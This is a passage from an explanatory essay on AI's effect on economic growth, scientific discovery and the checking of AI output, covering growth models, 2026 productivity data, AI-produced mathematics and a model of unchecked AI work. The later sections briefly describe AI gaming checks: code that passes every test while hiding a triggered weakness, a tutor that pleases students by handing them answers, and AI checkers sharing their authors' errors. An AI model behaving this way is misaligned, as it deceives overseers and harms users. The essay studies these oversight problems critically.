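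Weak links limit whole economies too. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The user still has to decide what to compute and persuade somebody to act on the answer.

Jones and Tonetti put this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI could do the tasks behind a share *s* of the economy infinitely well, total output would be multiplied by

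(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives 1/0.98, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does a third of the economy's work infinitely well, which is roughly their figure for all the work that could be done remotely on a computer. Output rises by half if σ is 0.5, by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and to more than three times its old level if σ is 0.75. The gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from past data.

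These gains are also one-off. They exclude the effects of a change in the pace of discovery when the remote workers that AI replaces are scientists.

### What economists expect

The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would add at most 0.66% to US total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and equipment used to produce it, so it is the usual stand-in for *A*. He estimated that about 20% of tasks are open to AI and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%, and 14% of 4.6% is roughly 0.66%.

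Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of the empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points *a year*, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and leaves out discoveries made by AI, so his estimate doesn't test Amodei's forecast, which is mostly about discoveries.

Jones and Tonetti do include discoveries. They first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth, using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. They found that machines get better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped moving tasks to machines in 1950, 87% of productivity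 growth up to 2023 would have been lost, or 57% with a σ of 0.1.

They then let AI automate research as well as production and used the model to project growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If all machines instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

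If people have to keep doing a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year, but if machines can take over every task, growth explodes. In the slower version of the model, the two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years.

The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) considers even the fast version of the model too slow. It cites a version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because it thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, which economists have good historical reasons to treat as serious constraints. Past machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks, so a loom or a computer could not be switched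 to whichever task was holding up production, whereas a sufficiently general AI could be. How far the history of those machines applies to such an AI is a matter of judgement.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because, according to Fortune (2026), most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing.

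In Restrepo's economy, output is roughly the sum of what computers and people produce, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker. If everyone's work together is worth 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, people earn half of all income. If computers supply 9,900, people earn 1%, even though each person's pay may be no lower than before. Growth then depends on computing power alone. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth decoupled from human labour. Such an economy also depends almost completely on AI, since output would fall by 99% without it but by only 1% without human workers.

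Restrepo and the two Stanford economists therefore disagree mainly about whether and when the last weak links will disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a third possibility, from a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. AI has to strengthen almost every link in the chain to make a country much richer, but somebody can do great damage by breaking just one, for example by using an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

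| | What AI does | Effect on growth | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Makes some existing tasks cheaper | At most 0.66% more productivity after ten years | Few tasks are worth automating soon |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Automates work and research at the historical pace | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Tasks that still need people |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Improves machines everywhere as fast as computers have improved | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | Essential tasks that always need people, if there are any |
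| Jones | Removes weak links over time | Large, but delayed | The vast majority of weak links have to go first |
| Restrepo | Can do all valuable work | Follows the growth of computing power; no date | The supply of computing power |

### The productivity figures for 2026

US output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026* reports that British output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, based on official figures that use a new method. Output grew by 2.0% while hours worked fell by 0.5%.

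Output per hour can rise without any new ideas if companies buy more machines for each worker or use their existing machines more intensively. Building many data centres could therefore raise output per hour before the centres are put to any good use. Growth in total factor productivity, which allows for the extra equipment, looks much weaker. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. After a further adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, total factor productivity fell by 0.42%. The bank's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* attributes much of the recent strength in output per hour to investment and more intensive use. Since early 2023, these have contributed 1.3 percentage points to growth in output per hour, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022.

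So the official measure closest to the *A* in the equation shows no boom, but it is too noisy to reveal a small effect. Within four quarters, the adjusted annual rate swung from +2.35% to −2.19%. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which nobody could detect in such data. The effect in the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model would also be too small to detect. Their fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, and the American figures show little sign of that.

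A productivity boom might also be under way but not yet visible. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s on, but Fortune reports that efficiency failed to improve for years before it surged. The San Francisco Fed notes in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* that people recognised the surge of the 1990s only once it was well under way.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than the year before. The survey relies on managers' impressions, and profit is a poor measure of discovery because competitors soon copy good ideas and customers get most of the benefit. Still, if AI were already transforming most businesses, that percentage should be rising.

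### Where discovery has sped up

Any effect of AI on research should appear in counts of discoveries before it appears in the economy. METR, the evaluation group that examined Anthropic, collected every public series of such counts it could find and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found a sharp acceleration in one field, a probable one in another and no clear change in a third.

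The sharp acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws overall grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. The extra flaws may be less serious on average, or attackers may not have used them yet.

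METR found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year, and almost none of its code is credited to AI. METR calls this something of a puzzle, since AI companies often announce algorithms that their models have improved. Companies may be keeping the best ones secret, and they may also be spending far more on searching for security flaws than on chess. The lack of clear acceleration matters for growth because a faster algorithm saves money immediately, which a theorem seldom does.

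Whether AI was accelerating mathematics was still uncertain in August, but it no longer is. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. METR counted three problems from established lists that AI had helped to solve by August and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

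In October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model had worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The results address 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of 500 leading open problems, and at least three are worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days, and 42% came with complete, computer-checked proofs.

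The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost \$100 to \$1,000 in computing. The model succeeded on about one problem in eleven, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success is perhaps \$1,100 to \$11,000. A mathematician's monthly salary could pay for several successes.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. The most famous of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models. Nor did the AI systems mainly pick off false conjectures by finding a single exception. Among the top 300 problems,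 counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Ranking problems by mentions favours the ones mathematicians like to talk about, which may not matter much to anyone else. But a jump from four a year to 32 in half a year is far too large for the choice of list to explain.

Mathematics has few weak links, because nobody has to grow cells, enrol patients or get a permit, and a computer can often check the result. It therefore shows roughly how research works when AI supplies nearly all of the effort and almost nothing else takes time, but most of the research that the economy depends on has more weak links.

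In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to digital sound and images, but by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the results, because advances in mathematics tend to lead eventually to advances in science and technology. If mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some practical. The alternative is to leave the work of understanding them to AI as well.

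### Proteins and medicines

Amodei expects the largest gains in biology, where results have to work in living things. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Such work usually needs specialised software, some of which still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets tested. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

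A hit rate of 11% means that a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs to find one that binds, which is quite practical. Specialised software has reached higher rates. BindCraft, a protein-design program, had success rates of between 10% and 100% in 2025, depending on the target, though the targets weren't the same. But it is new for a general model to be able to do this at all. To work as a medicine, a design that binds must also reach the right tissue, do something useful there and not poison the patient.

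Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, has got further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. However, the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger and longer trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

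Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein rentosertib would target to having a molecule ready for further testing. Human testing, from the first trials to the end of this trial, took about three more years, and AI did little to shorten it.

The Japanese company Takeda announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had beaten a placebo in two large final-stage trials, a stage most drugs never reach. Chemists designed it with software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Other candidates have failed. The American company Recursion used AI to find a new use for an existing compound in treating a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it in May 2025 after longer-term data failed to confirm the early signs of benefit.

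If AI made highly effective drugs much more common, trials could be shorter, as Amodei expects. The drugs just described haven't shown that yet.

### More papers, fewer topics

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, regardless of what researchers study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), a study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, suggests that AI also changes what they study. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

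The first set of numbers probably overstates how much AI helped these scientists. Ambitious researchers with well-funded laboratories are more likely to adopt a new tool, and they would have published more anyway. Most of the papers predate AI agents, which may affect the choice of topics differently from earlier AI tools.

The narrowing makes sense, though. AI works best where there are plenty of data, so scientists who want to use it will move to those fields. Each scientist benefits, but together they crowd into the same areas and leave others empty. In the equation, crowding lowers λ, so each extra unit of research effort adds less knowledge. The number of papers would still rise. A reduction of 4.63% is small next to a tripling of output, but a count of papers doesn't measure what is lost when nobody studies a topic.

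Evidence of a boom also needs more checking when people expect to hear it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at the research laboratory of an unnamed large American company. The company had supposedly given randomly chosen groups of scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, one group after another, which is close to an ideal experiment. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The reported gains were largest for the best scientists, and 82% of the scientists reportedly enjoyed their work less. The findings gave both optimists and pessimists something to cite. Newspapers covered the paper widely, and Acemoglu and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, praised it publicly.

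In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the laboratory and its AI tool were supposed to work. The two economists couldn't resolve the doubts this raised, so they took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT said in May that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where Toner-Rodgers had posted it and from the journal that was considering it. Other researchers had by then been citing the paper's 44% figure for six months.

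## How AI output can outrun checking

The MIT paper on AI and materials research, written by one student, stood for six months before the university disowned it. An AI system can write hundreds of papers in a day, but the people who might check them have no more time than before. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this imbalance economically. Christiano had worried that AI would serve whatever goals people can measure. The economists add the cost of finding out whether it has served any other goals, and they argue that an economy can boom while people stop paying that cost.

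### The price of doing and the price of checking

In the model, every task has two costs. The cost to automate, c_A, is what a firm pays to have AI do the task. It equals the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. Firms hand a task to AI once c_A drops below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

The cost to verify, c_H, is what it costs a person to find out whether the result is any good:

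c_H = w × t / S

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until a mistake would appear, and *S* is the expert's experience, which helps in spotting mistakes before they do damage. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. At the same wage and experience, a result whose mistakes take ten years to appear costs about half a million times as much to verify as one whose mistakes appear in ten minutes. People verify a result only if c_H is below *B*, the most they are willing to spend on checking it.

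That formula probably exaggerates the burden of slow results. An expert can wait for a hundred outcomes at once, and waiting takes no working time. Catalini and colleagues reply that the expert remains liable for the outcome throughout. That liability is a real burden for an investor or a surgeon, but it doesn't obviously grow in proportion to the wait.

The two costs sort all tasks into four zones.

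| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **AI is not cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks. AI can do 60 of them more cheaply than people can, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks AI can do more cheaply minus the share people can afford to check, which here is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points. The *verified share*, s_v, is the fraction of AI's work that people can afford to check reliably, which here is 40 out of 60, or two thirds.

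In this example, AI does 20 tasks unchecked, twice as many as the gap suggests. The 10 tasks that people could check but AI can't do cheaply shrink the gap without making anyone safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the difference but use the gap as a rough gauge because the two numbers converge once AI is cheaper at everything. The paper also defines s_v in one place as a share of all tasks and in another as a share of the tasks AI does. Only the second definition makes sense in what follows.

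### The leak

Unchecked work can still be good work. How often it is depends on alignment, τ (tau), which runs from 0, when AI systems pursue something other than what people intend, to 1, when they do exactly what people intend. In the model, alignment needs upkeep. It improves with the time people spend on steering and checking, *T*, and decays as the measurability gap widens. If both stay constant, alignment settles at

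τ = T / (T + η × gap)

where η (eta) says how sensitive the systems are to going unchecked. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, spending a tenth of human time on oversight holds alignment at only 0.2, and spending half of it gets to 0.56. With no oversight at all, alignment decays towards zero.

This decay is an assumption. An AI system that developers leave unchanged wouldn't obviously become less aligned just because nobody checks its work. In the paper, the decay occurs because new systems learn from the output of older ones, "a photocopier of a photocopier", so uncaught errors build up over generations. That is plausible, but its speed would depend on how developers choose their training data, which the equation leaves out.

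Work that nobody checks and that doesn't match what people intended becomes the leak, X_A:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of AI labour. Catalini and colleagues call the leak a "Trojan Horse" because it looks like ordinary production. One of their examples is a codebase that passes every test but contains a weakness that stays hidden until a particular event triggers it. Another is a tutoring program that pleases students by giving them the answers.

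The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Illustrative example | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour, L_a | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Verified share, s_v | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Alignment, τ | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| Verified work | 80 | 500 | about 6 times |
| Unchecked work that matches what people wanted | 18 | 400 | about 22 times |
| Leak, X_A | 2 | 100 | 50 times |

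AI labour grows tenfold. Useful output, counting only verified work, grows about sixfold, while the leak grows fiftyfold. Alignment has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.8, and people still check half of the work. But the leak is the product of the amount of AI labour, the unchecked fraction and the misaligned fraction, and all three have risen.

### The Hollow Economy and the Augmented Economy

The leak uses up computers, electricity and money, so the model subtracts it from what the economy could otherwise consume or invest. An extra unit of AI labour is worth having if its verified work adds more than its leak takes away. In the later column above, an extra unit brings half a unit of verified work and a tenth of a unit of leak, so it is worth having if a unit of verified work adds more than a fifth of what a unit of leaked work takes away. Below some critical level of alignment, each additional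 AI worker makes people poorer.

Catalini and colleagues call an economy past that point a *Hollow Economy*. Measured activity grows explosively, but people control less and less of it, and a growing amount serves no human purpose. Eventually the hidden faults appear together, perhaps after an unusual event that no test had covered, and people are left rich on paper but without working infrastructure.

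In the *Augmented Economy*, AI labour grows only as fast as people can check it and insure the results. In the model, a society that tolerates a leak of 10 units can safely use 500 units of AI labour under the earlier conditions in the table but only 100 under the later ones. To raise this limit, a society has to make results easier to inspect, give experts enough practice to stay good at checking, and make firms pay for the damage their AI does.

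Firms need that last push because they bear the whole cost of checking but only part of the cost of failure. A firm that pays for a tenth of the damage will stop checking when another dollar spent on it would still prevent ten dollars of harm. The share of AI output that is verified can therefore fall even if nobody is reckless or deceived.

According to the paper, the leak might not be a loss if people regard AI systems as their successors, because resources that pass to the systems would then be an inheritance. The model has a parameter for this, which can be set anywhere between treating AI as a parasite and treating it as an heir.

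### Where the concealment comes from

Catalini and colleagues prove several propositions but don't calibrate their model to data. Nobody knows the value of τ or η for any real industry, and the curves in the paper are illustrations. The propositions show which way things move if the assumptions hold, but we can't use them to work out whether the leak today is 0.1% of AI work or 10%.

The widening of the gap also depends heavily on the paper's assumptions. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the formula for human checking, so more computers can only push the two costs apart. The paper also defines verification to exclude any checking that becomes measurable, such as running a program's tests, which it immediately counts as execution. Since this definition removes checking that has become cheap, the verification that remains will always be scarce.

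The crucial claim for a *hidden* loss, though, is that the economy appears to prosper. The paper describes a "metric illusion" in which measured GDP "explodes" as AI agents trade, write code and file lawsuits. But its production equation does not imply this growth. The equation multiplies AI labour by the verified share, so unchecked work adds nothing to output.

If AI labour in the later column of the table doubles to 2,000 units while people still check 500, the verified share falls to a quarter. Output stays the same because the amount of verified work hasn't changed, but the leak triples from 100 to 300, reducing consumption and investment. Anyone watching the economy would see stagnation and falling investment, which would warn of the problem rather than hide it.

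The boom comes from an extra assumption, made in the text but not in the equations, that buyers will pay full price for work they can't check. GDP statistics record what buyers pay for, so they would then count all 1,000 units in the table's later column, a tenfold rise, although verified work has risen only sixfold. That could well happen for a while, since companies buy software and research every day without being able to judge them.

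It is less clear whether the leak could stay hidden, and the paper's own account of the market gives a reason to doubt it. The paper describes a "lemons" market, the economist George Akerlof's term for one in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. But Akerlof's buyers know that many of the products are bad, so they offer less for all of them, and the falling price reveals the problem. The leak would stay hidden only if buyers couldn't tell which work is bad and also didn't know how much of it is. That requires failures to appear late or to be hard to trace to their cause.

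The equations also leave out the delayed crash. The paper describes hidden debt that accumulates until it comes due, but the leak in its equations is a yearly flow, and no variable adds it up or triggers a crisis. The paper's precedents are the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, the 2021 failure of the Texas power grid, and Zillow, an American property company whose pricing software led it to systematically overpay for houses. These were real failures of systems that had looked efficient. But Zillow noticed its losses and shut the business down the same year, and people did not permanently lose the ability to intervene in any of the three cases.

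The model also leaves out good work that nobody checks. This work makes up 400 of the 1,000 units in the table's later column, but the equations count it as neither useful output nor harm. In practice, unreviewed code that works is useful. If such work were counted, useful output would grow ninefold across the table, from 98 to 900 units, and the renaissance would look considerably better than it does in the paper.

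The equations support the claim that a leak can grow much faster than useful work. They don't establish that prosperity would hide the leak, and none of their variables measures whether people can still correct or stop the systems.

### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues describe a false-confidence trap that arises when AI is used to check more work. An AI check gets cheaper as computing power grows, and soon costs less than one by any human expert. The verified share then rises and the measurability gap closes, but an AI checker trained on much the same data as the author will tend to find the same mistakes convincing.

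The model represents this danger with a correlation penalty, which multiplies the rate at which alignment decays and which the paper assumes is much greater than 1. As written, the equation does not produce the trap, because the penalty multiplies the measurability gap. If AI checking has closed the gap, the penalty multiplies zero and alignment is safe. The argument works only if decay depends on the true gap between what AI does and what anyone *reliably* checks, which is larger than the gap people see. The paper makes that distinction in words but uses one symbol for both gaps. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the size of the penalty, which can only be determined by measurement.

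*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of AI models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the study counted how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

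An AI checker misses more mistakes when it tends to make the same errors as the AI whose work it checks. Suppose an AI author gets 100 questions wrong, and an AI checker answers the same questions and objects whenever its answer differs. If the checker has a 10% error rate and its errors are independent of the author's, it will get about 10 of the 100 wrong and approve perhaps 3 where it happens to choose the same wrong answer. If the same questions are hard for both systems, the checker might get 50 wrong, and if it chooses the author's answer on 60% of those, it approves 30. A second and third checker of the same kind would catch few of those 30.

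*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that trend has continued, the best available checker for a frontier model may also be the one most likely to make the same mistakes.

These measurements were made in 2025 on exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how large the penalty is for AI agents doing research in late 2026. Some of the correlation may not come from shared faults, because some wrong answers tempt everyone, including people. A few official answers in such tests are also mistaken. Accurate models that agree on the right answer are then marked as making the same error, which would make them look more correlated than they are. On the other hand, a mistake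 can be harder to find in a long research argument than in an exam question, where the checker chooses from a short list of answers.

A checker can also do things the author didn't do, such as run the program, repeat the calculation by another method or look up the data. These checks help because a program that crashes will crash no matter which AI model wrote it. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on the Monad blockchain in which mathematical verification found bugs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, even at a very high effort setting.

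### Checkers that don't share the author's mistakes

The best reply to the model is that AI has recently made this different kind of check much easier. A *formal proof* is written in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. The best-known such program, Lean, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Only a small part of Lean has to be correct for its checks to be reliable, and that part uses neither training data nor judgments of plausibility. Lean will reject an invalid step even if every other AI system would accept it, so correlated errors are no longer a problem for checking the steps of a proof.

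Until recently, few people could produce such proofs because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 years of expert labour. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and it also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

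The project started from existing "fuzzing" tests, which programmers often use to check whether a library crashes when fed vast numbers of random inputs. A fuzzing run, however long, covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude instead proved that no input of less than 64 megabytes would cause a crash from any of 239 starting points for such tests. The number of possible inputs within that limit has more than 150 million digits.

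Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the proofs took about a billion lines of code in Rocq, another proof-checking system. People will never read them and don't need to in order to know that the steps are valid.

AI has done the same for one of the most famous proofs in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, and mathematicians had been working on a formal version for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed one in 11 days, largely by itself. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading all those lines at one per second, without sleep, would take five months.

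Formal proofs can also expose errors in human work, because Lean won't accept a step just because readers found it convincing. That matters most for proofs too long for anyone to check alone, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. Dozens of mathematicians wrote its roughly 15,000 pages over decades, and hardly anyone alive could claim to have checked them all.

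Claude's formal proofs contradict the most important part of Catalini and colleagues' model. The cost of checking some kinds of work now falls with computing power, as the cost of doing it does, and there is no correlation penalty for the steps the computer checks. Catalini and colleagues allow for "easy verification" in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They also say that tamper-evident records of how an AI system produced a result could make checking easy for more tasks. AI-written proofs now make checking easy for some software. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) gives three reasons why AI coding has made engineers keen on formal verification. Engineers understand their programs less well, so they need another way to be sure of them, and AI makes verification quicker. The third reason, perhaps the most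 important for business, is that once programs are very fast to write, the remaining gains lie in making sure they are correct.

The main disagreement is about how far the growth can go. Formal proof suits claims about numbers, programs and other things people can define exactly. It can't establish that a drug is safe or that an alloy will last thirty years, because these depend on what happens in patients and in metal. AI has so far reduced the effort of checking most in fields where checking was already relatively easy. In other fields, the concern based on the model still applies.

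### 722 manuscripts in a day

AI output may outrun checking even in mathematics, one of the easier fields to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimated each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. OpenAI also warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

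About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to a November post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete proofs at 42%. The other 400 or so papers depended on human readers to check them, and few experts are qualified to read any given paper. If a careful reading took two weeks per paper, which would be quick for research mathematics, reading them all would take about 16 years of full-time work.

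OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

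Three withdrawals out of 722 papers put the error rate at 0.4% at least, since nobody could have read all the papers in a day. More worrying, a single wrong sign caused all three withdrawals. When AI systems build quickly on one another's unchecked results, an early mistake can spread a long way before a person checks it, and human mathematicians who cite the same results will spread it further.

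金融界 quotes a group of professional mathematicians, founded to protect mathematics from AI, who objected to the release. They said that nobody in the field had asked for the work and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, reposted their statement. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI were also cautious about what the company had achieved, describing the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

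In the model's terms, AI labour had grown much faster than checking, and the verified share had dropped to about half. But the shortfall was public. OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the unformalised papers, published its corrections, and explained the fault in each withdrawn paper. Anyone could see which results came with formal proofs. A pharmaceutical or chip company using the same kind of model in private would have no comparable reason to publish its error count.

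### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

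Mistakes of this kind can be much harder to see. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, which saves a lot of trouble in writing proofs. A theorem about a fraction may then be true in Lean for a case where mathematicians would normally call the fraction undefined. Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly safe from this problem because its statement takes one line and involves only whole numbers. A theorem about more exotic objects may depend on hundreds of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong.

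People therefore still have to read the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do, though it is far shorter than the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification. Their example is an experiment by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but Claude had also decided what the Lean version looked like and what to prove about it, so the exercise didn't establish that the toolkit was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, but this doesn't affect the logic of their argument.

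If AI writes both the program and the specification, correlated errors return. The AI may build the same misunderstanding of what people want into both, and Lean will confirm that they match. Claude seems to be fairly good at writing specifications. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, describes a test in which Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring, which is meant to confirm that a specification is equivalent to a reference version, accepted 81.3%. The scoring may be too strict, or "arguably valid" may be too generous. To find out, someone has to read the specifications and decide what each problem called for.

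A correct specification can also be too narrow to show that software does its job. Anthropic's proofs show that certain programs won't crash or misuse memory, but an image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could meet the same specification. The proofs are still valuable, since attackers often exploit memory errors.

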